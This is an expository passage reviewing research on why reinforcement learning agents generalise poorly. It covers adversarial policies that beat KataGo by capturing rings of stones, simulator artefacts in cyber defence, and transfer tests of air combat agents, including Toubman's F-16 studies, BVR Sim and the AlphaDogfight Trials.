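Some of the artefacts concern what the agent can see. A simulator stores whether each machine is compromised, and a programmer can easily give this information to the agent. A real defender only has alerts, logs and monitoring tools, so workshop participants called such inputs "magic" observations. A reactive policy that depends on one has no substitute for it when it is unavailable. Other artefacts concern time. In many simulators, the attacker and defender take turns and every action takes one step, whereas real attackers don't wait for the defender to act, and restoring a machine can take minutes.

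Hicks and colleagues separate errors in the simulated network from errors in how the agent is connected to it. Even a perfect copy of the network would produce a useless policy if the agent received information it couldn't get in a real one. They recommend checking a simple simulator against a more faithful one that runs real software on virtual machines. They also mention a British defence research programme that tried to transfer an agent from a simulator to a real system, which had some success but took a lot of engineering work. These points rest on the judgement of experienced people, and the paper doesn't measure how much return an agent loses to any one artefact.

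### Opponents that training never produced

The effect of an unfamiliar opponent is unusually clear in Go, because the board and rules stay the same and only the other player changes. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes a move based on the current position and the moves that led to it, and the full program then searches possible continuations before choosing a move. Without the search, KataGo is close to a reactive agent, and it still plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe.

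Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. These attackers played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could consult its network to predict its replies, but in a game they could only place stones or pass. The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

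So they trained a new attacker against the repaired program. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo without search. Search gave KataGo only limited protection. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of continuations the program examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker still won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original program at that setting, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits.

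The attacker loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, because KataGo misjudges rings. For most of a lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Self-play probably did little to correct this, because a copy of KataGo misjudges rings too and won't attack one that its opponent has failed to protect. After studying the attacker's games, one of the researchers, a strong Go player, used the same weakness to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, without a computer's help.

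KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the self-play games from positions with such rings. The old attacker then won none of its 50 games against a later network that used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on newer networks and tried two more. In one, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's games in each round played against the latest attacker. In the other, they trained a professional-level program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that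 this might be why it misreads large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Newly trained attackers had the following success.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | capture after KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
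| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, by the ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, by a separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Attackers beat every defence, though some defences made this harder. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the defender's training computation to win most games at 512 visits, but it won almost no games at 4,096. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers but still lost to slightly different rings, so it had learned to handle the examples without learning the general idea. Human players find the differences between these rings subtle, and each ring is about as easy for them to defend against as the others.

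The result for the transformer counts against the view that convolutional networks are to blame. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, despite never having played this program before. Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as the likely remaining cause, although they can't exclude that some other network would do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that one might. It combined convolutional and transformer layers and reduced an adversary program's chance of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, KataGo's earlier defences also looked good until someone trained a new attacker against them. The newest KataGo network in these tests is from May 2024, so later versions may do better.

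These win rates come from a deliberate search for the opponent KataGo would do worst against, whereas an ordinary generalisation gap averages over a distribution of test opponents. KataGo is still as strong as before against people who play normal Go. How much the weakness matters depends on which opponents it is likely to face. In war or computer security, opponents deliberately look for weaknesses, so the worst case deserves more weight. Hicks and colleagues note that most simulators for cyber defence still use attackers with a fixed strategy, and they expect defenders trained this way to be brittle.

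### Changing one factor at a time

Any of these causes could lower the score, and the richer world usually differs from the training world in several ways. The tester can separate the causes by testing the trained policy with a single factor changed.

| What the tester changes | What stays the same | What a large drop suggests |
|---|---|---|
| the position or look of a suspected cue | layout, physics and opponents | the policy relies on the cue |
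| the starting state, to one off the agent's usual path | the rest of the training world | the agent lacks practice in such states |
| one part of the simulator, for a more accurate version | task, starting states and opponents | the policy depends on a simulator error |
| the opponent | rules and physics | the policy is tuned to the old opponent |

The permeable wall is a good model for such a test because it tested two explanations against each other that both fitted the agent's earlier behaviour. A tester can also check for simulator errors directly by running the policy in the real system and comparing each recorded state with the one the simulator predicts. The runs should come from the trained policy, since recordings of other pilots may never include the one odd angle at which the simulated missile always hits.

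Even a clean test needs a control, because a change can make the task harder for every agent. Some of the test levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used had no solution. They also trained agents only on the exceptional kind of level, and those agents' scores gave a realistic estimate of the best possible result. A drop in another agent's score suggests a problem with that agent if the score falls well below this estimate, but if the score matches it, the drop is due to the harder levels.

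Researchers can also test an explanation for a failure by changing the suspected cause and retraining the agent. The CoinRun agents improved when the researchers moved the coin in 2% of the training levels, which is strong evidence that the fixed position had caused the failure. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network didn't remove its weakness, which is evidence that the network wasn't the cause.

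Testing one change at a time can miss causes that work together. Suppose a fighter agent wins 80% of its training fights, 70% with a new opponent, 70% with a new aircraft, and 30% with both. The two separate drops add up to 20 points, but the combined drop is 50. The extra 30 points come from facing both changes at once, perhaps because the new opponent forces the agent into turns that the new aircraft can't make. A tester who finds two changes that each look harmless should therefore try them together before trusting the policy.

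### When the richer world is easier

A richer world is not necessarily harder, since it may contain weaker opponents than the training world or more routes to the goal. Random disturbances could also help some policies. For example, they might have freed the greedy agents in miner if those agents were stuck repeating a failing move.

The return in any context is the best achievable return minus the agent's regret. Write $B$ for the average best return and $G$ for the agent's average regret in each set of contexts. The generalisation gap then splits into two parts:

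$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \left(B_{\text{train}} - B_{\text{test}}\right) + \left(G_{\text{test}} - G_{\text{train}}\right).$$

The first bracket measures how much harder the test world is than the training world for an ideal agent, and the second measures how much further this agent falls short of the ideal in the test world. Suppose that the best possible policy wins 70% of fights in training and 95% in the test world, while the agent wins 60% and 70%. The agent's regret rises from 10 points to 25, even though the gap of −10 points suggests that it generalises well. It gained only 10 of the 25 points that the easier test world made available, and any of the four causes could explain the shortfall.

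We also can't judge by human standards which world is easier for a given policy. Any Go player would find an amateur easier to beat than KataGo, but the program that beats KataGo by capturing its rings of stones loses to amateurs. It is better to compare the policy with an agent trained directly in the richer world, like the specialists for the Québec houses.

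## What happened when learned air combat rules met a second enemy and human pilots?

The F-16 experiment includes such a comparison. Toubman and colleagues sent experienced pairs of fighters against two enemies, and also trained inexperienced pairs against two enemies from the start. The experiment is more than ten years old and used a simple simulator, but people can read the rules its agents learned, and Toubman later tested similar agents against fighter pilots. The work was meant to give pilots more varied opponents in training simulators. Toubman points out that writing one opponent by hand takes three kinds of specialist, so air forces have few such opponents. Pilots who know an opponent's habits may then exploit them instead of practising what the exercise should teach.

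### How dynamic scripting chooses rules

The fighters learned by dynamic scripting, a form of reinforcement learning first developed for computer-controlled characters in video games. An expert writes the rules, and each rule has a weight, a number that rises when the rule seems to help. The algorithm never rewrites rules or adds new ones. Toubman describes the method as a cycle of three steps.

The algorithm first draws a fixed number of rules from the stock to form a script. A rule's chance in each draw is its weight divided by the total weight. If the weights add up to 1,000, a rule with weight 200 has a 20% chance and a rule with weight 50 has a 5% chance. The script then flies the aircraft. When several rules match the aircraft's observations, the one with the highest priority decides the action, and the expert sets these priorities in advance. After the fight, the algorithm adjusts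 the weights of the rules it used. In the 2015 experiment, the adjustment depended on a reward $r$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{adjustment}(r) = \max\left(50(2r - 1),\ -25\right).$$

With a reward of 0.9, the formula gives 50 × 0.8, so the weight rises by 40. A reward of 0.5 changes nothing. With a reward of 0.2, the first term is 50 × (−0.6) = −30, but the limit reduces the loss to 25, as it does for every reward below 0.25. Toubman and colleagues made the largest gain twice the largest loss so that one unlucky fight wouldn't lower a good rule's weight too much. The total weight stays constant, so when one rule loses weight, the others gain it and become more likely to appear in the next script.

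A well-aimed missile can miss, so luck affects who wins. In the simulator that Toubman describes, a missile is certain to hit if it has flown less than 50 kilometres, and its chance of hitting falls to zero at 80 kilometres. In *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations* (2015), Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues reported that chance hits and misses had sometimes led to the wrong rewards and punishments. The transfer experiment therefore rewarded a fighter according to the probability that its missiles would hit. The missiles were dummies, and a random draw based on the same probabilities decided who won, so a fighter could earn a high reward and still lose. The results below are win rates, not rewards, though the two are closely related.

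The simulator leaves out much of real flight. Aircraft move in two dimensions without gravity or aerodynamics, and their radar covers only a cone in front of them. The experiment can show how well the rules work against a different enemy, but it provides no evidence about the reality gap.

### From one enemy to two

The lone enemy in training had three tactics. In the default tactic, it patrolled and attacked the learners when it detected them. In the second, it also dodged missiles, and in the third, it attacked only at closer range. It kept a tactic until it lost a fight, then picked one of the three at random. Each pair of learners had 150 fights, and Toubman and colleagues repeated the process 150 times. The learners' average win rate rose from 40.7% in the first fight to 64.4% over the last 30.

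The researchers then added a second enemy. In three of the tests, both enemies used one of the familiar tactics, with the second flying half a patrol circuit behind the first. The fourth test introduced a new tactic called lead-trail, in which the second enemy flies directly behind the first. The first enemy turns away when the learners detect it, and if they follow, the second can fire at them. The table shows the percentage of fights won. The gap is 64.4 minus the experienced pairs' result in their first fight against two enemies, before any further learning.

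| Tactic of the two enemies | First fight, experienced | Gap in points | First fight, untrained | Last 30 fights, experienced | Last 30 fights, initially untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79.3 | −14.9 | 43.3 | 80.8 | 73.5 |
| Evading | 49.3 | 15.1 | 33.3 | 61.8 | 56.3 |
| Close range | 77.3 | −12.9 | 54.7 | 74.9 | 69.0 |
| Lead-trail (new) | 36.7 | 27.7 | 20.0 | 58.1 | 53.1 |

Experience with one enemy helped against every tactic, including the new one, but the experienced pairs still won far less often against the new tactic than they had at the end of training.

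The gaps are rough, partly because each first-fight figure comes from only 150 fights, while the training figure averages 4,500. Chance alone could move a first-fight figure by 6 to 8 points either way, which is too little to explain a gap of 27.7 points.

The training figure also mixes three tactics in unequal shares. Because the enemy changed tactics only after losing, it spent more time on the ones that beat the learners. If the learners' win rates against the three tactics were steady, their long-run average under this rule would be the harmonic mean of those rates, which gives more influence to the low ones. Applying the same weighting to the first fights against two enemies with familiar tactics gives

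$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{79.3} + \frac{1}{49.3} + \frac{1}{77.3}} \approx 65.5.$$

This is almost the same as the 64.4% from training. The negative and positive gaps for the familiar tactics therefore probably reflect how hard each tactic is to beat more than the effect of the second enemy. Adding that enemy seems to have made little difference overall as long as its tactic was familiar.

Toubman and colleagues also caution that the second enemy may have made the task easier. A single hit won the fight, so the learners had two possible targets instead of one. But the second aircraft could also shoot at them, so the net effect is unclear. The researchers suspected an easier task mainly with the default and close-range tactics, where the experienced pairs did well from the start and hardly improved. They left the question for further research.

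The results after more practice roughly show what the available rules could achieve. Against the new tactic, the experienced pairs improved from 36.7% to 58.1%, recovering 21.4 of the 27.7 points. This suggests that most of the gap came from how the agents had learned to fight rather than from a harder task. Against the evading tactic, practice recovered 12.5 of 15.1 points. The rules may allow higher win rates than the agents reached, so the share of each gap due to learning could be larger than these figures suggest.

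### Slower learning against the new tactic

The experienced pairs finished 5.0 to 7.3 points ahead of the pairs that had started untrained. But the experienced pairs had also practised more in total, so the comparison doesn't show that practising against one enemy is better than spending the same extra time against two.

The experienced pairs' early advantage against the new tactic didn't last. Each group flew 22,500 fights against it, and the untrained pairs won 11,338 while the experienced pairs won 10,348. Toubman and colleagues give the difference as −9.6%, but it should be −8.7%, which is the 990-win gap divided by the untrained pairs' total. The experienced pairs started and finished ahead, so they must have fallen behind in between. Excluding the last 30 fights of each run, they won about 43% and the untrained pairs won about 50%.

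According to the researchers, some rules learned against one enemy worked moderately well against the new tactic. These rules had high weights, so the algorithm kept choosing them and was slow to find a better combination. This explanation is plausible, and the win counts support it better than the researchers' measure of learning time, which is the number of fights a group needed to exceed its own final average. The experienced pairs needed 86 fights and the others 64, but the experienced pairs had a higher target (58.1%, compared with 53.1%). Against the three familiar tactics, the experienced pairs needed fewer fights despite the higher target.

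### Different figures in the thesis

A chapter of Toubman's 2020 thesis is based on the 2015 paper. The design and the 64.4% win rate in training are the same, but the results for the fights against two enemies differ, most of all for the new tactic.

| Result against the new tactic | 2015 paper | 2020 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| First fight, experienced | 36.7% | 46.0% |
| First fight, untrained | 20.0% | 45.7% |
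| Last 30 fights, experienced | 58.1% | 49.8% |
| Last 30 fights, initially untrained | 53.1% | 45.4% |
| Gap from the 64.4% in training | 27.7 points | 18.4 points |

In the thesis, experience gave almost no advantage in the first fight. It seemed to speed up learning, as the experienced pairs took an average of 21.6 fights to reach Toubman's "turning point", compared with 42.4 for the others. A pair reaches this point when it has won more than half of its last ten fights, which can happen by luck. A pair that wins 46% of its fights has about a 28% chance of winning at least six of any given ten. The difference is therefore weaker evidence of faster learning than it appears.

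The thesis also makes it harder to tell why the new tactic caused trouble. The agents won 46.7% of their first fights against the evading tactic, which they had met in training. The gap was 17.7 points, so a familiar tactic was almost as damaging as the new one. Further practice against the new tactic recovered only 3.8 points, whereas in the 2015 paper it recovered most of the gap. The paper's figures suggest that the agents lacked practice against the new tactic, while those in the thesis suggest that it is hard to beat with the available rules.

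In both versions, the default and close-range tactics were easy, the evading and lead-trail tactics were hard, and experienced pairs finished 4 or 5 points ahead against the new tactic. But the size of the gap against that tactic is much less certain than either table alone suggests.

Because the rules are readable, they give some clues about what carried over. After training against one enemy, the lead fighter had a high weight on the rule for turning 180 degrees away from an incoming missile, but the pair hadn't settled on which aircraft should fire. Toubman suspects that this evasive rule, together with some missile-firing rules that had gained weight, was enough to start the learning against two enemies. The agents may also have learned to follow an enemy that turned away, because a lone enemy has no partner to attack them as they follow. This habit would then become dangerous against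 lead-trail, but the experiments didn't isolate this cause.

### From scripts to state machines

Before testing learned opponents with pilots, Toubman found a problem that didn't show in the win rates. At certain moments, the scripts looked erratic and indecisive. For example, when a fighter was attacking one aircraft while another attacked it, small movements by the two enemies could trigger its attacking and defensive rules in turn, so it kept switching between them. Toubman thought this might even work well in automated fights, but no human pilot would fly like that, so it was unacceptable in a training opponent.

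Toubman therefore replaced the scripts with finite-state machines. A finite-state machine has named states, such as "patrol" and "attack", each with its own behaviour, and conditions for moving between them. An aircraft that is defending itself can stay in its defensive state when a new target appears on the radar. Toubman's stated reason for the change is that the aircraft needs to remember what it is doing and why.

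These opponents store their current state, which is a small memory, so they are not strictly reactive agents. The earlier scripts weren't necessarily purely reactive either, because their language let a rule store a label such as "patrolling" for other rules to read. The change suggests that a little memory can be enough to stop an agent from switching back and forth. That conclusion rests on Toubman's impression in early trials, since no pilots rated the original scripts for comparison.

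Dynamic scripting could still be used for learning, with states and their transitions replacing ordinary rules. Toubman split up four state machines that professionals had written for training simulators. He added variants of the parts, such as a 90-degree turn in the opposite direction, to give the algorithm more choice. The algorithm then selected one version of each part according to the weights, within a fixed template that ensured the parts fitted together.

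The learners now flew in teams of four against four scripted aircraft. They had 40 fights against one starting formation and then 40 against another, keeping their weights between the two sets. The reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, because Toubman couldn't get the preferred reward to work in the new simulator. At the end, he kept the version of each part with the highest weight. He repeated the process for four starting formations of the learning team, one for each handwritten opponent.

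### Sixteen pilots and five assessors

Sixteen active-duty F-16 pilots of the Royal Netherlands Air Force then flew against the generated and handwritten opponents in a simulator with four cockpits. A former pilot replaced one who had to leave partway through. The pilots flew in teams of four and met the eight opposing teams in random order, without knowing which ones came from machine learning.

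Five experienced weapons instructor pilots watched recordings of the fights. They had too little time for all 33, so Toubman used 16 recordings from two teams that had met all eight opponents. The assessors rated nine statements about each fight from 1 to 5, the first eight by how often something happened and the last by how much they agreed. The table gives the average ratings. Toubman reversed the scores for the fourth statement, so a higher number means the pilots in the fights had fewer chances to fire safely.

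| What the assessors rated | Handwritten | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots had to change their tactical plan | 3.04 | 3.25 | equivalent |
| Pilots had to change how they used their missiles | 2.07 | 2.33 | equivalent |
| Opponents came close enough to affect tactical choices | 3.18 | 3.92 | different |
| Pilots could fire without being under threat (reversed) | 2.26 | 2.71 | undecided |
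| Opponents responded to the pilots' formation and position | 3.29 | 3.42 | equivalent |
| Opponents responded to the zone where the pilots' missiles were effective | 2.75 | 3.33 | different |
| Opponents moved realistically | 3.82 | 3.70 | equivalent |
| Opponents behaved intelligently | 2.86 | 2.96 | equivalent |
| Opponents tested the pilots' tactical skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | equivalent |

Toubman used an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test can't establish that two averages are equal. With few ratings, it may miss a real difference. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the averages differ by at least a chosen margin, and they count as equivalent only if the ratings provide enough evidence against that assumption. The averages were equivalent for six of the nine statements. For the other three, he ran an ordinary test, which found a significant difference for two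 and was inconclusive for one.

The margins were generous, between 0.59 and 1.00 points on a five-point scale. Toubman calculated them from the number and spread of the ratings, so they don't reflect how large a difference would matter to a pilot in training. Noisier ratings widen the margin. The test also treated the ratings as independent, although the same five people rated the same small set of fights. The five agreed only moderately, and Toubman names the small number of raters as a limitation.

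It was also easier for the generated opponents to be equivalent to the handwritten ones because they consisted of parts of the handwritten ones and variants of those parts. Some similarity was therefore likely whatever the algorithm learned. Still, one assessor, who didn't know where the opponents came from, found some of the generated manoeuvres interesting for training but unrealistic, because they seemed to bring no direct tactical advantage.

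The thesis concludes that the generated opponents are valid for training "to a moderate extent", and Toubman regards validation as still partly open. In an interview with the journalist Nieke Roos, he went further and said that they were at least as good as the handwritten ones. That is defensible as a statement about the ratings, if more pressure on the pilots counts as better. Within the 90% confidence intervals, the generated opponents are rated at most about half a point worse on any statement, but the ratings don't measure which opponents would win more often.

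### Why equal ratings don't show equal performance

The assessors judged how the opponents behaved, and an opponent can behave convincingly and still lose. If two teams both forced the pilots to change their plan in every fight, both could receive the highest rating on the first statement, even if one won only 10% of its fights and the other won half. Equal ratings also mean only that the generated opponents resembled the handwritten ones, whose average rating for intelligent behaviour was slightly below "sometimes".

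Toubman analysed the ratings but not the results of the fights, so he did not measure the generalisation gap. That would require comparing the learned opponents' win rate against the scripted teams at the end of training with their win rate against the pilots. The comparison would also need a baseline, such as the handwritten opponents' results against the same pilots.

An opponent in a training simulator is there mainly to help pilots learn, so ratings were a reasonable choice. A more direct test would be whether pilots improve more after practising against generated opponents. Toubman considered such a test but saw problems in choosing the task, the measure of skill and the training schedule. He recommends studying training value next, since even an unbeatable opponent might teach pilots little.

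Learned agents can win far less often against people than against a program. Toubman describes a small 2013 study in which Teng and colleagues trained a neural network for close-range air combat. After 120 practice fights, the network won 93% of the time against an opponent with fixed behaviour. Its win rate peaked at 40% against trainee pilots and stayed below 10% against experienced pilots.

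## Do neural air combat agents carry over to other opponents, aircraft and real flight?

The network of Teng and colleagues lost to experienced pilots, who were a new kind of opponent in a familiar simulator. Later neural agents have also had to fly unfamiliar aircraft and fight in larger teams, and at least one has controlled a real F-16. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, sorted the research into 24 groups of studies and found that three-quarters of them used neural networks. Most of the agents were reactive, acting only on their current observations.

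### One policy in five aircraft

In *BVR Sim* (August 2026), Sun and Tan tested how well a policy trained in one aircraft could fight in others. BVR Sim is an open-source simulator for combat beyond visual range, where pilots find the enemy by radar and fight with missiles. They trained the policy with PPO, using only the F-16 in one-on-one combat against a rule-based opponent. They then froze the policy and had it fly 960 fights in each of five aircraft types.

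The policy chooses how much to change the aircraft's heading (by up to 45 degrees), altitude (by up to 80 metres) and speed (by up to 80 metres per second), and whether to fire. It does this every 0.4 seconds in the simulator's standard scenarios. A flight controller, a conventional program with separate settings for each aircraft type, turns these commands into movements of the control surfaces and throttle. When the policy chooses to fire, the simulator picks the target and the weapon.

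Sun and Tan ran every test twice, once with each aircraft's own controller settings and once with the F-16's settings in every aircraft. They did the same with a second policy that had trained in all five aircraft. The table gives the percentage of fights won and includes a rule-based agent for comparison.

| Aircraft | Trained in F-16, own controller | Trained in F-16, F-16 controller | Trained in all five, own controller | Trained in all five, F-16 controller | Rule-based agent |
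|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 65.9 | 65.6 | 31.9 |
| F-15 | 47.4 | 24.9 | 52.9 | 35.7 | 3.8 |
| F/A-18 | 22.0 | 1.9 | 33.5 | 0.8 | 11.4 |
| F-22 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 77.1 | 0.3 | 44.3 |
| F-4N | 32.5 | 26.0 | 47.1 | 44.7 | 8.8 |
| Average of all five | 47.0 | 21.2 | 55.3 | 29.4 | 20.0 |
| Average without the F-16 | 45.5 | 13.2 | 52.7 | 20.4 | 17.1 |

The policy trained only on the F-16 won 45.5% of its fights in the four unseen aircraft when each had a suitable controller, 7.3 points below its win rate in the F-16. When every aircraft used the F-16's controller settings, the policy won 13.2% of its fights in the unseen aircraft, 39.9 points below its F-16 win rate.

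The F-22 results show most clearly that the failure lies in the controller. The F-16 policy won 80.1% of its fights in the F-22 with that aircraft's own controller and none with the F-16's. The other policy had trained in the F-22, but it also won almost no fights there with the wrong controller, so familiarity with the aircraft didn't help when the controller couldn't carry out the policy's commands.

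A command such as "turn 30 degrees to the right" means the same in every aircraft whose controller can execute it, so what the policy learned about when to turn stays useful. If the controller's settings suit a different aircraft, it moves the control surfaces by the wrong amounts, and the policy has to make its next decision from an unintended position. The F-4N's performance fell much less than the F-22's with the wrong settings, presumably because the F-4N responds to them more like an F-16.

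Only the policy transferred zero-shot, because someone had to prepare a controller for each aircraft. Those controllers compensated for much of the difference in dynamics. An agent that steers the aircraft directly would have to handle all of that difference itself.

The average gap of 7.3 points also combines very different results. The F-16 policy did 27.3 points better in the F-22 than in the F-16, but 5.4 points worse in the F-15, 20.3 worse in the F-4N and 30.8 worse in the F/A-18. Without the F-22, its average in unseen aircraft would be 34.0%, and the gap would be 18.9 points.

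Some of these differences must come from the aircraft themselves. The policy trained in all five aircraft won 65.9% of its fights in the F-16 and 52.7% in the others. This 13.2-point drop is larger than the F-16 policy's 7.3-point drop, so the average gap may reflect harder aircraft rather than a lack of practice in them. But the policy trained in all five is only a rough guide to what is achievable. Its win rate in the F-16 was 13 points higher than the F-16 policy's, so the F-16 policy was well short of the best possible result even in its own aircraft. The rule-based agent is an even worse guide to difficulty, since it won 3.8% of its fights in the F-15, where both learned policies won about half.

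Sun and Tan could recover only the overall win rates from an older experiment, so the variation in results between training runs is unknown. In 960 fights, chance can move a win rate near 50% by about 3 points either way, which is too little to matter when comparing controllers. All the fights were one against one, in one simulator, against one fixed opponent. Sun and Tan therefore claim only that a frozen policy can remain useful in several aircraft if each has a suitable controller, not that it works in any aircraft.

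### Larger teams with familiar opponents

*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) also divides the decisions between two levels, but uses learned networks for both. Three low-level networks steer the aircraft: one attacks, one manoeuvres into a good position behind the enemy, and one keeps away from it. A commander network selects one of the three for each aircraft, and selects again after at most 15 low-level steps. The fights are at close range with cannon only, between mixed teams of F-16s and A-4 Skyhawks. Each aircraft type has its own networks, so the study doesn't test transfer to a new aircraft.

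The low-level networks trained in single combat at four levels:

- The opponent flew towards random points.
- The opponent flew towards the agent and fired at it.
- The agent fought against itself.
- The opponent in each episode was a random choice from the networks that the previous level had produced.

The F-16's attack network from the final level won 64% of its fights against the previous level's version, lost 15% and drew the rest.

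The commander then trained in battles of three against three. The opposing aircraft had no commander and used the same low-level networks in a random mixture of 40% attacking, 40% positioning and 20% defending. For the tests, Selmonaj and colleagues changed the mixture to 70%, 20% and 10%, increased the teams to as many as ten aircraft each, and allowed ten times as long for each battle. The agents won 90% of the battles with three aircraft a side, 87% with five and 83% with ten.

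Performance thus fell by 7 points when the number of aircraft rose from three to ten. The small loss makes sense given what the commander observes. For each aircraft, it receives information only about that aircraft, its two closest enemies and its closest friend. This input has the same size in every battle, and it can be much the same in a large battle as in a small one.

The tests are weaker evidence on unfamiliar opponents, because the enemy still flew with networks from training, only in different proportions. In ten-against-ten battles, the learned commander chose attacking 72% of the time, positioning 21% and defending 7%, almost the same mixture as the enemy's. The agents probably won by timing their manoeuvres better, not by handling manoeuvres they had never met. Selmonaj and colleagues give no win rates for the original mixture, so the effect of changing it is unknown.

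For comparison, a single network with no separate commander was trained directly against the mixed opponents. It won none of its battles at any size and lost at least 94% of them. Because this network lacked both the hierarchy and the four levels of training, the comparison doesn't show which of the two made the difference.

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, included harder tests. The aircraft moved in two dimensions, and the commander ordered each one to escape or to fight one of its two nearest enemies. The commander had a recurrent network, so it was not strictly reactive. The fighting networks went through five levels, with opponents that stayed in place, moved at random, followed a script, used an earlier network, and finally used a mixture of earlier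 networks. The commander again trained with three aircraft a side, against enemies that fought about 75% of the time and otherwise fled. In tests with the same team size and the same mix of fighting and fleeing, it won 63.7% of battles and lost 16.2%.

The table shows which parts of each test were new to the commander.

| Study | Battle | Team sizes | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional | 3 against 3 | as in training | familiar networks, new mixture | 90% wins |
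| Three-dimensional | 10 against 10 | new | familiar networks, new mixture | 83% wins |
| Two-dimensional | 2 against 2, 4 against 4, 5 against 5 | new | as in training | over 50% wins |
| Two-dimensional | 2 against 4, 3 against 5 | new, outnumbered | as in training | similar shares of wins, losses and draws |
| Two-dimensional | 3 against 3 | as in training | always fighting | nearly 50% wins, more losses |
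| Two-dimensional | 3 against 3 | as in training | always escaping | mostly wins, hardly any losses |
| Two-dimensional | 10 against 10, 15 against 15 | new | as in training | mostly draws |

Different time limits could explain much of why the two studies seem to disagree about large battles, with "mostly draws" in one and 83% wins in the other. The two-dimensional study doubled the time limit for its largest battles, while the later study multiplied it by ten because most large battles otherwise ended in draws. The simulators and weapons also differed, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference is due to the time limit.

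When the two-dimensional agents heavily outnumbered the enemy, some aircraft fled even though the commander had ordered them to fight. Selmonaj and colleagues suspect that the fighting networks had practised too little in lopsided battles. If so, this is another failure caused by unfamiliar states, since having more friendly aircraft nearby did not make the battle harder.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

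In 2020 the AlphaDogfight Trials tested agents against opponents built by other teams. DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised the trials as a low-risk first step in its Air Combat Evolution programme, which was meant to end with live flights in full-scale aircraft. Eight teams entered agents that flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one combat at close range. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second. The agent had three networks for steering and a fourth that chose between them ten times a second.

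The simulator made the agents' task easier than a pilot's. Fifty times a second, it gave them the enemy's position, velocity and orientation without sensor noise, whereas a pilot has to judge these by eye or get them from imperfect instruments. Lockheed's steering networks also received the enemy's angle of attack, the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. They had no memory, but they received the change in many of these values over the last ten steps, or a fifth of a second, which gave them some information about the past.

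Firing was also simple. An aircraft did damage whenever the enemy was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a distance $d$ between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}.$$

This gives 0.2 at 2,500 feet and 0.8 at 1,000 feet, so a second of fire did four times as much damage from the shorter distance. The agent didn't have to allow for the flight of a shell, and it never ran out of ammunition.

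Lockheed's agent had trained against itself and about thirty other opponents, including scripted aircraft, its own earlier versions and imitations of the other teams' agents. In the competition, it faced the teams' real agents and beat enough of them to reach the final, where it lost to Heron Systems' agent.

The way Lockheed's agent lost to Heron's suggests a generalisation gap that its developers had created themselves. In most fights, the two aircraft flew straight at each other while firing. Heron's agent kept attacking at very short range, but Lockheed's broke off inside 800 feet to get into a better position for the next pass. Lockheed's agent scored 7% more hits in total, but from further away, so each did less damage. It often didn't survive the first pass, though the winner had only a little health left.

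Pope and colleagues suspect that this habit came from training, where they gave the aircraft ten times the normal health. This made fights last longer once one aircraft had the other in its sights, which gave the agent the practice it needed in those situations. An aircraft with that much health nearly always survives to make another pass, so giving up a shot for a better position is sensible, but with normal health it may not get another pass. They also left the enemy's health out of the agent's observations, so a reactive agent could not tell when one more second of fire would win the fight.

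This explanation wasn't checked by retraining the agent with normal health, but it fits the fight results well, since the agent did well whenever it survived the first pass.

After the tournament, the agent won all five fights against a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. Five fights against one person is a small sample, since an agent that wins 55% of the time would win five in a row about once in twenty attempts. The pilot also flew in a virtual reality cockpit, where an icon showed the enemy's direction when it was out of view and a red signal showed when he was under fire. His experience came from real aircraft, so he had to adapt to a new environment, while the agent stayed in the simulator where it had trained. The agent could beat an expert under these conditions, but the result doesn't measure how well it would do in the air.

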